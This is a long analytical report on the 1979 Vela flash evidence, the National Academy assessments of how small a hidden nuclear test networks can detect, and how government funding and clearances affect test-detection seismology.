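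The full report is secret, but De Geer and Wright (2018) reconstructed its main findings from a letter Berman wrote in December 1980. Three hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, recorded a strong pulse at 02:43 UTC. The navy's team estimated from the way the sound had spread out in time that it had travelled about 10,000 km. At 1.5 km per second, that takes 111 minutes, which means the sound started at 00:52, within about a minute of the flash.

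This match is less exact than it looks. An error of 10% in the estimated path would change the time by 11 minutes. The sound also arrived from the south-southwest, whereas the suspected test site, near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, is southeast of Ascension and only about 6,600 km away. De Geer and Wright think the sound bounced off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. Such reflections are common, but they give analysts more than one route for matching a sound to a suspected source.

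The panel and the laboratory described the recordings so differently that they may not have been discussing the same ones:

| | White House panel | Naval Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the signal | Perhaps a few decibels above the noise | 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 to 1 |
| Frequencies used | A band 1 Hz wide around 16 Hz | 11 to 14 Hz |
| Other signals | 176 above the background in 156 hours | None with similar features in the 30 days before or after |

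The last row matters most. If 176 signals arrived in 156 hours, there is a 31% chance that at least one would fall within ten minutes of any chosen time by accident. A match would then be weak evidence, multiplying the odds of an explosion by about three at most. If such a signal turned up by accident only once in 60 days, the chance would be about 1 in 4,300. A match would then easily outweigh the factor of 16 in the panel's reasoning, even allowing for several possible routes. De Geer and Wright suggest that the panel may have looked at a noisier station in Newfoundland, or at a weak direct signal at Ascension instead of the stronger reflected one.

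The naval analysis also has weak points. The sound was 12 decibels stronger than that of a French test of 35 to 40 kt recorded at a similar distance, although the supposed explosion was only about a twentieth as large. De Geer and Wright attribute this to the French device exploding hundreds of metres up and the other at or near the surface, where much more energy enters the water. The laboratory also compared the signal with French tests over atolls with shallow lagoons, but the Prince Edward Islands have no such lagoon, and the shelf between them is 50 to 200 m deep.

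Berman (2019), in *The VELA Incident*, makes a mistake about the timing of the flash. He recalled that American and Soviet tests took place ten minutes before sunrise at the highest measuring point, and that the flash matched this rule at the islands to within a second, which he thought was the "smoking gun". De Geer and Wright calculate that the flash came 2 hours and 24 minutes before sunrise there, and the height of a mountain could account for only a few minutes of the difference. The mistake, in a statement written 40 years later, does not discredit the underwater recordings, but it is a reason to want the original analysis rather than a recollection of it.

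### A ripple in the upper atmosphere and iodine in sheep

The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a disturbance moving north through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, at about the right time to have come from the flash. The DIA put the chance of a coincidence at no more than 1 in 50. However, investigators also searched for unusual auroras, infrared flashes, particles reaching weather satellites and many other signs. If they had made 20 independent searches, each with a 1 in 50 chance of an accidental match, they would have had a 33% chance of finding at least one. The naval team itself rejected a connection between the Arecibo reading and the flash. Garwin says he had to take a Los Alamos scientist aside to explain a mistake in the scientist's calculation of the wave's direction.

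Radioactive iodine would be more direct evidence. Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. Sheep that eat contaminated grass concentrate it in their thyroid glands. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee had regularly tested glands from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for years. He found a faint signal in sheep slaughtered on 22 October 1979 and weaker hints in two samples from November. When he measured the same glands nine months later, the signal had gone, as expected for iodine-131.

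The signal was weak because so much time had passed. Only about 7% of any iodine from 22 September would have remained when the sheep died, and just over 1% when Van Middlesworth measured the glands in November. He at first thought he had found nothing, but changed his mind in February 1980. Specialists then disagreed about how far the signal stood out from the background. Van Middlesworth put it at six standard deviations, a naval expert at five and an Energy Department scientist at one. In February 1981 all three settled on 3.1.

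De Geer and Wright's own calculation gives nearly the same result. The detector sorted gamma rays into channels by energy. Iodine added about 300 counts across four channels, each with a background of about 1,100. The significance is therefore

300 / √(2 × 4 × 1,100) = 3.2 standard deviations,

where the 2 allows for random error in both the sample and the background subtracted from it. Random variation alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand measurements. The calculation does not cover changes in the background itself, such as natural radon in the room, and a separate measurement of the same sample gave only about a third as much iodine.

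Weather maps show that air from near the Prince Edward Islands could have reached southeastern Australia by 26 September, when rain fell on sheep pastures there. A test is therefore a credible source of the iodine, but the maps do little to confirm its location, because the prevailing westerlies would have carried debris towards Australia from much of the Southern Ocean. De Geer and Wright ruled out medical and other civilian sources, but found no other measurement in the southern hemisphere that supported the iodine result. They argue that the cloud was too thin for the air filters of the time to detect.

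The panel seems to have taken this evidence too lightly. Alvarez wrote that the panel "quickly discarded" the iodine, Arecibo and underwater evidence. Panofsky later wrote that the detector used for the sheep glands had no shielding and reacted to parcels that people carried past it. According to De Geer and Wright, he had confused this detector with another instrument in the same laboratory, and the one used for the glands had four inches of lead around it.

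### The charge of a whitewash

In June 1980 Jack Varona, a senior scientist at the DIA, told State Department officials that the panel's report was a "whitewash, due to political considerations". He said it used "flimsy" evidence and that most of the evidence supported an explosion. The government's weapons laboratories largely agreed with him about the flash. The National Security Archive's collection includes a Los Alamos study that found "strong evidence" of a nuclear explosion and a Sandia study that found the signal fully consistent with a small one.

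The White House had a motive. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt only six months before the flash, and an Israeli test would have forced him to choose between punishing Israel and ignoring American law on nuclear proliferation. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide who believed there had been a test, recalled a senior State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept saying so. On 27 February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb.

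A motive does not show that the panel slanted its findings. Garwin is "absolutely sure" that there was no apparent pressure, and says that the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their analysis. He is defending his own work, but Berman, one of the panel's harshest critics, also considered Ruina "a decent man who honestly believed in the findings of his panel". In February 1980 Ruina passed on information from an Israeli colleague that pointed to an Israeli test, which he would have had little reason to do if he were trying to hide one. Officials dismissed the information.

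Varona's charge also reached the State Department partly at second hand. In *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, Martin (1980) describes checking it with Varona after a colleague had written down Varona's remarks from a briefing. Varona stood by the word "whitewash", but said there was no evidence of a hole in the sea floor or of two sighting towers on the islands, both of which the colleague had recorded as facts. Some of the panel's critics were not disinterested, because they had helped to design or run the detection system whose reliability the panel questioned.

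The White House could influence the outcome without asking anyone to be dishonest. It decided that the panel would examine only technical evidence, which excluded Ruina's Israeli source from the report. It also chose the chairman, controlled access to secret data and decided when to publish. The panel did no better on the tests of independence than the one the CIA appointed in 1997. But the 1997 panel rejected its sponsor's accusation, whereas Ruina's reached the conclusion most convenient for the White House. The Ruina panel's finding therefore needed more support from evidence that others could check.

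### What the panel left out about the satellite

Wright and De Geer's 2017 reanalysis concentrates on the mismatch between the sensors, the panel's main objection to the nuclear explanation. They found that the panel's report did not mention a fault in the satellite's memory. From July 1972 to March 1978, the fault erased everything the sensors recorded after about 30 milliseconds, which includes most of the long pulse from an explosion of more than about 1 kt. After the memory recovered, the satellite detected only one confirmed explosion before the 1979 flash, and it was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The last good comparison was therefore seven years old, and nobody knew how the two sensors would have compared on the long pulse of a real explosion in 1979.

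The satellite also picked up background light, mostly sunlight reflected from the Earth. Its electronics normally cancelled this out but stopped once a flash triggered the sensors. The background then added a changing amount to the recording as the satellite rotated. In earlier explosions this effect usually began after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel's graph left out the readings from that point on. But in tests after the September flash, it sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds and once after only 2. If it also began early on 22 September, it could have distorted the long pulse and made the sensors disagree.

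This seriously weakens the panel's case, because its graph compared the whole flash with shortened records from a younger satellite. It does not show that background light caused the mismatch, since nobody has demonstrated that the background at that moment had the right size and shape. The satellite also passed laser calibration tests, although a laser pulse of about a millisecond is a poor substitute for the long pulse of an explosion. The panel had considered stray reflections late in its work and judged them unlikely, without fully explaining why.

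Wright and De Geer also argue that the flash did not belong in the zoo. It lasted 380 milliseconds, longer than any of the zoo events they could check, and its short pulse rose more slowly than theirs and matched on both sensors. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, two teams fired tiny particles into the kind of sunshade that surrounded such sensors. The impacts produced sharp flashes much like those in the zoo, but nothing like a full double pulse. Meteoroids may therefore explain some zoo events without explaining the 1979 flash, though they do not account for the zoo events that triggered both sensors.

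One of Wright and De Geer's calculations is wrong. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were below a chosen brightness and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If these features are independent, the chance that an event has both is 39/83 × 3/83, or 1.7%. Wright and De Geer say that this would happen once in about 5,000 events, or almost 1,400 years of observation by one sensor, but a 1.7% chance means once in about 59 events, or 16 years. They appear to have applied the 1.7% to the whole collection of 83 events instead of to each one. Their better argument, which does not depend on this calculation, is that no zoo event had two pulses that matched an explosion in timing and strength on both sensors.

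Wright and De Geer have a stronger case against the panel's proposed cloud of debris. The satellite had 26 sides, 24 of them covered with solar panels, and only the six panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into view. When a fast particle hits brittle material like a solar panel, up to 90% of the debris flies off at right angles to the surface. Debris leaving those six panels at that angle would have moved away from the sensors' line of sight. Most debris that did cross it would have passed within 1.5 m, too close for both sensors to record almost identical short pulses. The dimensions are partly guesswork, because they come from photographs and drawings, but the panel had offered no worked model.

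The nuclear explanation also requires awkward assumptions. The short pulse rose unusually slowly. Computer models can reproduce this if about 8 tonnes of material surrounded the bomb. That could mean a test on a barge, but in another model 100 tons of surrounding seawater removed the short pulse altogether. The barge would also have been in one of the roughest parts of the ocean with a storm approaching. Two other American satellites with partly overlapping views detected nothing, perhaps because of cloud or because the explosion was outside their view.

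The public evidence makes a nuclear explosion look more likely than the panel's odds of one to four. The main argument against an explosion is now much weaker, and the proposed alternative is harder to believe. The evidence still falls short of proof because the iodine signal is faint and outsiders cannot examine the underwater recordings.

### The report the panel never read

The Naval Research Laboratory sent its report of about 300 pages to the White House on 30 June 1980, more than five weeks after the date on the panel's final report. The panel had heard some early results, but according to Martin's memorandum, the latest findings "were not fully available" to it when it reported. The laboratory briefed the panel again on 3 December 1980, though Garwin came only the next day. The panel did not publicly revise its conclusion.

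Even within the panel, Garwin writes, only some members had extensive clearances for the technology and data of intelligence satellites. Berman's report required such clearances because it drew on naval and other secret sensors. Berman recalls that the panel objected to his findings partly because a CIA sensor that should have detected an explosion had recorded nothing. Any member not cleared for the details of that sensor would have had to take the objection on trust.

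A panel can guard against some of these problems by giving all its members the same access, waiting for the main technical studies and keeping the right to reopen its findings. Ruina's panel had no such right. Garwin explains that outside experts generally lose access to secret material once they submit their report, whereas government scientists may keep theirs. The panel's members, who were best placed to correct its conclusion, therefore could not see the evidence that might have changed it.

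The National Security Archive released the main studies of the flash in 2006, many with passages removed, and State Department files followed in 2016. *Editor's Note* (2018), from the journal that published the two reanalyses, argued that they made "a compelling case for declassification". The naval report remains secret, although Berman says a Los Alamos official told him it served as a textbook for training nuclear inspectors.

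Garwin replied to the reanalyses in 2019, for a Washington conference on the flash. He called the 2017 article a "good paper" and found valuable contributions in both, but still agreed with the panel's conclusion. He wanted to examine the underwater data in detail because he had served on a committee that overturned an apparently conclusive acoustic analysis of the shots that killed President Kennedy. If he could read the naval report, he wrote, he "might well recognize" the flash as a nuclear explosion, but he could not do so from a summary. He said he would have welcomed an invitation to review it at any time since 1980.

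## National Academy of Sciences assessments of test-ban monitoring

The Ruina panel investigated the cause of a single flash. In July 2000, two of its members, Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, began work on the broader question of how large a nuclear explosion a country could hide and what it would gain by doing so. They were part of a US National Academy of Sciences committee that published its answer in 2002. A second committee revised that answer in 2012.

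A general assessment like this estimates the chance that a network will record an explosion of a given size in a given region. It cannot show what happened on a particular day. Scientists can make these estimates before any accusation, and others can then use them to weigh an allegation of a test that left no signal.

### How the academy organised the studies

The National Academy of Sciences is a private, non-profit society of scholars whose 1863 congressional charter requires it to advise the federal government. The preface to *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) traces the academy's first study to General John Shalikashvili, whom the Clinton administration had asked to explore whether the Senate might reconsider the treaty. The State Department sponsored the study, and the Energy Department and three foundations helped fund it. The committee's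 charge covered maintaining American weapons without testing, monitoring other countries, and the benefits of hidden tests. It did not include whether the treaty was in the American interest, and the committee gave no verdict on that.

The academy's president appointed an 11-member committee chaired by John Holdren of Harvard. Harold Agnew, one of the CIA's three experts on the Vela flash, had run Los Alamos, and Albert Narath had run Sandia. Charles Larson was a retired admiral, and Paul Richards was the committee's seismologist. Spurgeon Keeny had headed the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty.

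The National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, produced *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) at the request of the vice-president's office and the White House science office. Ellen Williams of the oil company BP chaired a committee of nine, including Garwin and one other member of the first committee. A separate subcommittee of five, led by Lynn Sykes, supplied the seismology. Three of its members, Sykes, Richards and Gregory van der Vink, had publicly disputed American accusations against Moscow, and the other two worked at Los Alamos and Livermore.

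Both reports state that the academy chose members "for their special competences and with regard for appropriate balance". This statement does not explain how the academy checked for conflicts of interest, although several members had long worked on the policy they were reviewing.

Thirteen outside experts reviewed the draft of the first report, and nine reviewed the draft of the second. Two overseers appointed by the academy made sure that each committee considered the comments, but the committees did not have to accept them. The reviewers did not endorse the conclusions or see the final text.

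Security rules delayed the publication of both reports. The first committee held all but its opening meeting in secret and finished its draft in December 2000. Government agencies then checked the draft for classified information, the academy reviewed it, and the agencies checked the revised version. These reviews lasted until June 2002, so Shalikashvili had only a progress report from the committee when he wrote his own report to the president in January 2001. The agencies took about a year to review the second report.

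The second committee had access to the 2010 National Intelligence Estimate on the treaty, a secret joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. It wrote full classified and public versions of its report, with the same findings except for a few secret passages that the public version paraphrases. The capabilities of AFTAC's network appear only in the classified version, so outsiders can check the committee's figures for open and international networks but not its judgement that the American system is better.

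The academy's committees were chosen more independently than the Ruina panel or the CIA's 1997 panel, because the academy picked the members. But the government still helped pay for the work, controlled access to classified information and cleared the text.

### What the networks could detect

The 2002 committee expected a complete IMS to detect and identify any explosion of at least 1 kiloton that the tester did not try to hide. It thought the network would detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons, although confirming that an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection. These were largely forecasts, since the CTBTO had certified only three stations by October 2000. By February 2011 it had certified 264, the National Research Council reported, so the second committee could draw on a working network.

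Two NORSAR seismologists, Tormod Kværna and Frode Ringdal, mapped the smallest event that at least three stations would record with 90% probability. They used the 38 primary stations that were sending data in late 2007. The threshold was magnitude 3.8 worldwide and 3.4 for Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America.

The committee converted these magnitudes to yields with the formula

mb = 4.45 + log Y,

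where Y is in kilotons. The usual formula for Lop Nor multiplies the logarithm by 0.75, a value that comes from larger tests, which engineers buried deeper as the yield increased. The committee thought that nobody would conduct a very small test at the shallow depth this pattern implies, so below magnitude 4 it used 1 instead. This choice raises the estimated yield of small events. For the alleged Chinese test of June 2020, at magnitude 2.75, it gives 20 tons instead of 5.

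The committee's formula gives a yield of 10^(−0.65), or 0.22 kt, for magnitude 3.8. Where the rock weakens seismic waves, the formula's constant falls to 4.05 and the yield rises to 0.56 kt, close to the CTBTO's worldwide figure of 0.5 kt.

The National Research Council also calculated the yields that would have only a 10% chance of detection, because a cheater would not test at the 90% threshold, where the network would detect nine out of ten tests. These yields are roughly a third of those at the 90% threshold. States have usually needed several tests to gain confidence in a new type of weapon, and each additional test raises the risk of detection. If each test independently has a 90% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all of them escape is 81% for two tests and 35% for ten.

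The table combines these thresholds with the usual reductions for decoupling, 20 to 40 times in hard rock and 70 times in salt.

| Network and region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Firm contact with rock | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional networks, within 1,600 km | 10% | 2.2 | 6 tons | 100–200 tons | 400 tons |
| Regional networks, within 1,600 km | 90% | 2.8 | 20 tons | 400–900 tons | 1.6 kt |
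| IMS: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 10% | 3.0 | 40 tons | 0.7–1.4 kt | 2.5 kt |
| IMS: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 1.8–3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |
| IMS: other regions | 10% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 1.8–3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |
| IMS: other regions | 90% | 3.8 | 220 tons | 4–9 kt | 16 kt |

The June 2020 signal provides a rough check on these estimates. Its magnitude of 2.75 was well below even the 10% threshold for the IMS in Asia, so it is unsurprising that the CTBTO's bulletin did not include it. Under the regional figures, it had a nearly 90% chance of being recorded at enough stations to be located, yet NORSAR found it at only one. One miss does not disprove the regional figures, but they may be too optimistic for Lop Nor, where outsiders can get little Chinese data.

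The IMS figures may be optimistic there too. Kitov found that the Vienna bulletins start to miss events around Lop Nor below about magnitude 4.0, or about 350 tons by the committee's formula, which is four times its threshold for Asia. His counts go back to 2003, when the network was much less complete, so this comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

### How much a cheater could hide

Both committees took seriously only two methods of hiding a test: muffling it in a cavity and disguising it as a mine blast. The second committee thought the mining method had become less credible. A nuclear explosion would have to be less than a tenth the size of the mine blasts around it, which in practice limits it to about 10 to 50 tons. Miners also fire their charges in sequence, so a single large explosion would look suspicious even in a mining area.

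Decoupling was harder to assess because the committee had almost no new data. The estimate for salt rests on the Sterling test alone, and the larger Soviet test at Azgir achieved a reduction factor of only 10 to 20. Nobody is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, and the chemical explosions behind the estimate of 20 to 40 were no larger than about 10 tons. Theoretical calculations had overestimated the reduction by factors of 1.8 to 4, so a cautious evader would have to plan for a smaller reduction than theory predicts.

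The committee warned readers not to treat the table as a practical limit. The salt column, for example, gives 2.5 kt as the yield that could be hidden in Asia, but this assumes that an explosion that large can be muffled as effectively as the Sterling test was. If the seismic signal were reduced only as much as at Azgir, the hidden yield would fall to between 0.35 and 0.7 kt.

A muffled test in hard rock is also more likely to leak radioactive gas, which the IMS had become better at detecting. Monitoring for radioactive xenon was still experimental in 2000, but by February 2011, 26 stations were sending xenon data.

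The 2002 committee concluded that no one could confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kt from a complete IMS. Its successor set limits by location. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a cheater would have to stay below 1 kt even with full decoupling. The limit was a few hundred tons at most at well-monitored sites, and "a few kilotons" worldwide. The new limits were tighter for most places where Russia or China might test, and looser for the parts of the southern hemisphere with few stations.

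### What a small hidden test would be worth

To decide whether to join a test-ban treaty, a government has to know both what monitoring can detect and what a cheater could achieve with tests too small to detect. *Potential Impact of Foreign Testing*, the chapter on the second question by the National Academies' 2002 committee, compares cheating with two other situations, a treaty that everyone obeys and no treaty.

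Without a treaty, other countries could gain more from new tests than the United States, which had already carried out more than 1,000, compared with China's 45. India and Pakistan could perfect thermonuclear weapons, and other countries might follow. States that cheated under a treaty could achieve much less. The committee judged that China could not develop a new warhead with hidden tests of 1 to 2 kt. Russia could develop light battlefield weapons, but the committee thought these would not significantly change the threat to the United States, because Russia already had many tested designs.

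The 2012 committee looked more closely at hydronuclear tests, which it considered essentially impossible to detect from a distance. The United States carried out 46 during the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, mainly to check that a weapon would not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive went off by accident. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 and seems to have relied on them much more for weapons development. The committee accepted that such tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal, but it was less sure what China would gain, since China apparently had no experience with them.

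The committee still concluded that strategic weapons outside the range of past designs would require several tests of multiple kilotons, which a complete IMS and the American system would probably detect. Smaller hidden tests could produce weapons that threatened US allies. But the committee judged that the United States already had, or could make, weapons at least as capable, so it would not need to resume testing in response. This judgement, which connects the detection limits to treaty policy, depends much more on views about deterrence than on seismology.

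### The critics' case

Opponents in the 1999 debate had argued that other states would not respect a zero-yield ban and that nobody could verify one. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999), a paper written shortly before the vote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited press reports that American intelligence could not tell whether Russia had secretly tested that September. Spring feared that an elaborate monitoring system would create false confidence, because people would treat a lack of evidence as proof that nobody had cheated.

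The academy's committees agreed with Spring that very small tests could escape detection. They disagreed with him about how much such tests mattered.

Paul Robinson, a former head of Sandia who had negotiated with the Soviet Union on test verification, made a stronger argument about reliability. He told the Senate in 1999 that if the United States alone kept to zero yield, "we would be at an intolerable disadvantage". He returned to the argument in April 2012 at a Heritage Foundation discussion of the new academy report. The discussion was published as *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber 2012). He said that in 1995 the weapons laboratories had wanted permission for small tests to check that the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon still worked. The yield they requested is secret, but he put it below the range that the 2012 committee thought a cheater could hide.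 Russia might therefore be checking its weapons with small tests that the United States had given up.

The 2002 committee had already answered this argument. Russian tests of that kind would put the United States at a disadvantage only if it could not maintain its own weapons without testing, and the committee judged that it could maintain them. The second committee reached the same conclusion, and laboratory leaders told it that hydronuclear tests were not among their highest priorities. That testimony does not fully address Robinson's argument, because he may have had somewhat larger tests in mind. The committees' wider conclusion covers those tests, but the National Research Council made it conditional on "sufficient resources and a national commitment" to the programme that maintains the weapons. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, said at the same event that Congress had not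 provided them.

Robinson also called the 2002 committee "a stacked deck" because he considered its chairman the president's leading advocate for the treaty. Keeny's presence gives the charge some support, but Agnew, Narath and Larson were not typical arms control campaigners. Another complaint was that some committee members had advised the government in 1995 to reject the laboratories' request, and so were in effect assessing the consequences of their own advice.

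One of Robinson's criticisms misrepresents the 2012 report. He said the committee had moved the discussion from 1 kt down to 1 ton by assuming that a cheater would want a 90% chance of escape. But that assumption lowers the yield only about threefold, and the committee considered tests below 1 ton separately.

Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official, objected that detecting an event is not the same as verifying a violation. The committee had made much the same distinction, writing that proof of a small nuclear explosion would probably require radioactive debris or an inspection. It expected inspectors to have a good chance of finding evidence of a test above about 100 tons if they knew the precise location and nobody obstructed them, but Scheber pointed out that a country violating the ban would probably obstruct them.

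### Why the Senate did not vote again

Supporters of the treaty welcomed both reports, sometimes too eagerly. The Physics Today headline *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002) went well beyond the study, which had found the main technical concerns "manageable" and offered no overall judgement of the treaty. The timing was also poor, because by July 2002 President Clinton, whom Shalikashvili had advised, had left office, and George W. Bush's administration did not ask the Senate to reconsider.

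The Obama administration wanted ratification, and the second study was meant to inform a new Senate debate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) highlighted the study's findings that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing and monitor secret tests by other countries. Critics quoted the study's passages on Russian hydronuclear tests and on concealing explosions of a few kilotons. The Senate never voted on the treaty again. Ratification needs 67 votes if all senators are present, 19 more than the treaty received in 1999.

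Some obstacles to the treaty would have remained even with better detection limits. A bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy failed to agree on the treaty in 2009. Robinson argued that the treaty would never enter into force even if the United States ratified it, because too many of the other required states would stay out. Foster feared that ratification would weaken support in Congress for modernising American weapons. Both men had been official reviewers of the 2012 report and praised parts of it, but neither changed his mind about the treaty.

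Opponents still argue that small tests matter. The Heritage Foundation's *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table* asserts that Russia and probably China are conducting low-yield tests. It quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, as saying that most new designs "could be adequately tested at yields between one and ten kilotons". But the academy's committees thought tests that large would be very hard to hide, so Hecker's estimate fits their argument better than the foundation's.

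## Government money, security clearances and personal risk

Most of the seismologists who have judged test accusations, including those who contradicted the US government, work in a field that grew with Pentagon funding. Some also worked in government laboratories or advised the agencies they criticised. Scientists who need a government's money or access may come to share its view of a dispute, even if no official asks them to. These ties can also endanger the scientists, because an accused state may treat them as agents of its accuser.

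### How test detection built a science

Only a few dozen institutions practised seismology in the late 1950s, and they kept mostly paper records that outsiders rarely saw. When scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958, they had only one fully underground nuclear test to study. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth wrote in *Physics Today* in 1998 that American and Soviet scientists disagreed "along national lines" about what instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data. This split came before the large research grants, so money alone cannot explain it. The scientists were advising their own governments, and with so little data it was hard to prove either side wrong.

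The White House then appointed a panel of 14 experts under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways of improving detection. *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* urged the government to set up sample detection networks without delay. It also called for new instruments at the world's existing seismic stations within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone. At the end of March 1959 the panel added a long list of research that seismology needed. Its members included the seismologists Hugo Benioff, Jack Oliver and Frank Press; Press appointed the Ruina panel two decades later. The seismologists had therefore helped to recommend spending on their own field, though hardly anyone else could have judged what it lacked.

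On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department responded by assigning a research programme called VELA to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). VELA produced the satellites that recorded the 1979 flash, and its VELA Uniform branch dealt with underground tests. In May 1960 President Eisenhower announced a major expansion of that branch to support the test-ban negotiations, according to *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961).

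Federal spending on seismology rose from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million in 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*. Much of the money went to the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports that the government had spent $202 million on seismology for test detection by 1970. ARPA's yearly budget for seismic research and new arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982.

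Until 1983, ARPA gave universities about $6 million a year, roughly two-fifths of its average seismic budget from 1970 to 1982. American prices about doubled during the 1970s, so the same $6 million paid for only about half as much research by the end of the decade. The seismology committee of the National Academy of Sciences wrote that VELA Uniform had "spurred and underwritten" much of the field's growth, but it also credited oil exploration and the general expansion of science after the war.

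### Who pays now

In 1994 the Pentagon handed responsibility for this research to the Energy Department. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024) describes their understanding that the Energy Department would build a monitoring programme at the national laboratories and still let universities and companies compete for funds. The transfer took time, and in 1995 and 1996 the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory, now part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, was still pooling contributions from several offices, mainly to pay outside researchers.

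| Contributor | 1995 ($ million) | 1996 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 3.67 | 4.40 |
| AFTAC | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| ARPA | 2.37 | 1.81 |
| Phillips Laboratory | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| State Department | 0.60 | – |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 0.15 | 0.15 |

AFTAC supplied nearly a quarter of the 1995 total. A separate Air Force programme issued 57 grants and contracts for university research. Other scientists reviewed the quality of each proposal, while AFTAC and ARPA judged its relevance. AFTAC therefore helped choose what outside researchers studied, although they could not see most of its data.

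The main American funders today are the successors of these offices. The Air Force Research Laboratory still pays for work on test detection, and the Energy Department now funds such work through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The State Department has a smaller programme. Jih, a State Department official, says it focuses on getting results into use quickly, including for judging whether other countries comply with test bans. Its seismic research peaked between 2018 and 2021 and concentrated on calibrating particular regions. By 2024 funding was short and the department was looking for a lasting way to continue.

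The State Department is also the accuser in the dispute over China, so a seismologist who works under its contracts fails the financial test of independence there, whatever she finds.

The National Research Council notes that American spending before 1970 also paid for the original NORSAR array in Norway, along with several others. NORSAR now runs the Norwegian stations in the IMS, which governments fund jointly. Despite its early American funding, its director told the Pentagon in 1997 that the Kara Sea event was nowhere near the Russian test site.

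The ties are closer still in Britain, where the Atomic Weapons Establishment both makes the country's warheads and runs its seismic monitoring of foreign tests, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett point out in *Earthquakes and nuclear war*. Its staff gave talks at the 2022 British Seismology Meeting, which had a whole session on nuclear monitoring. The three critics call this seismology "as surveillance". This shows that the weapons establishment is close to academic seismology, but not that its scientists slant their results.

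### Permission to publish and permission to know

A government that pays for research can usually review a paper before the author publishes it. One example is a December 2020 paper by Youlin Chen, a Boston seismologist, on the magnitudes of North Korea's six nuclear tests and ways to tell them from earthquakes. Jonathan Landay of Reuters reported that the cover page named the State Department's arms control bureau as the sponsor and was marked "approved for public release".

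This approval means only that officials have no security objection to publication, not that they agree with the results or have checked the science. Readers also cannot tell from it which papers never received approval, or which passages an author removed to get it. If sponsors approve papers about North Korea more readily than papers about China, the open literature will look stronger on North Korea for reasons unrelated to the science.

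A security clearance allows a person to read secret information, normally only what she needs for a particular task. She must keep it secret even when it is relevant to a public argument. Clearances can also divide a group of experts, as they divided the Ruina panel.

AFTAC's closed records limit what both uncleared and cleared experts can contribute. An uncleared seismologist who finds only a faint signal from Lop Nor in the open records cannot tell whether AFTAC has a clear one, a faint one or none. A cleared colleague may know the answer but cannot disclose it. If correcting a mistaken article would require AFTAC's data, she has to leave the mistake alone, and outsiders may take her silence for agreement. Officials can meanwhile release the evidence that supports their accusation and withhold the rest.

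### Does the money capture the scientists?

The disputes of the 1980s are strong evidence against complete capture of the scientists by their government funders. ARPA was the main funder of university research on test detection and also a centre of resistance to the seismologists' findings. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a Columbia seismologist who took part in at least five congressional hearings recalls "exceedingly conservative people" at ARPA. He and others still published papers that contradicted the official view of Soviet tests. Government weapons laboratories also contradicted official suspicions, Livermore about the Soviet tests and Los Alamos about the Kara Sea event.

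Princeton University (2026) announced a February talk by Paul Richards, who challenged official claims in both disputes, on what happens when policy makers are hostile to a conclusion that technical experts strongly hold. Richards has taught at Columbia since 1971, and objecting is less risky for a tenured professor, who may lose a grant for annoying a sponsor, than for someone at a small contracting firm, who could lose her job.

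A simple calculation shows why findings against a funder deserve extra trust. Suppose an unbiased seismologist calls 80% of explosions explosions, and wrongly calls 20% of earthquakes explosions. Her verdict of "explosion" then multiplies the odds of an explosion by 80/20, or four. Now suppose that her funder wants to hear "explosion" and that a quarter of the time she gives that answer whatever the record shows. The chance that she says "explosion" becomes

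0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85% for a real explosion, and

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% for an earthquake.

Her verdict of "explosion" now multiplies the odds of an explosion by only about two. Her verdict of "earthquake" is as strong as before, because the pressure never pushes her towards it. She gives it for 60% of earthquakes and 15% of explosions, which is still a ratio of four.

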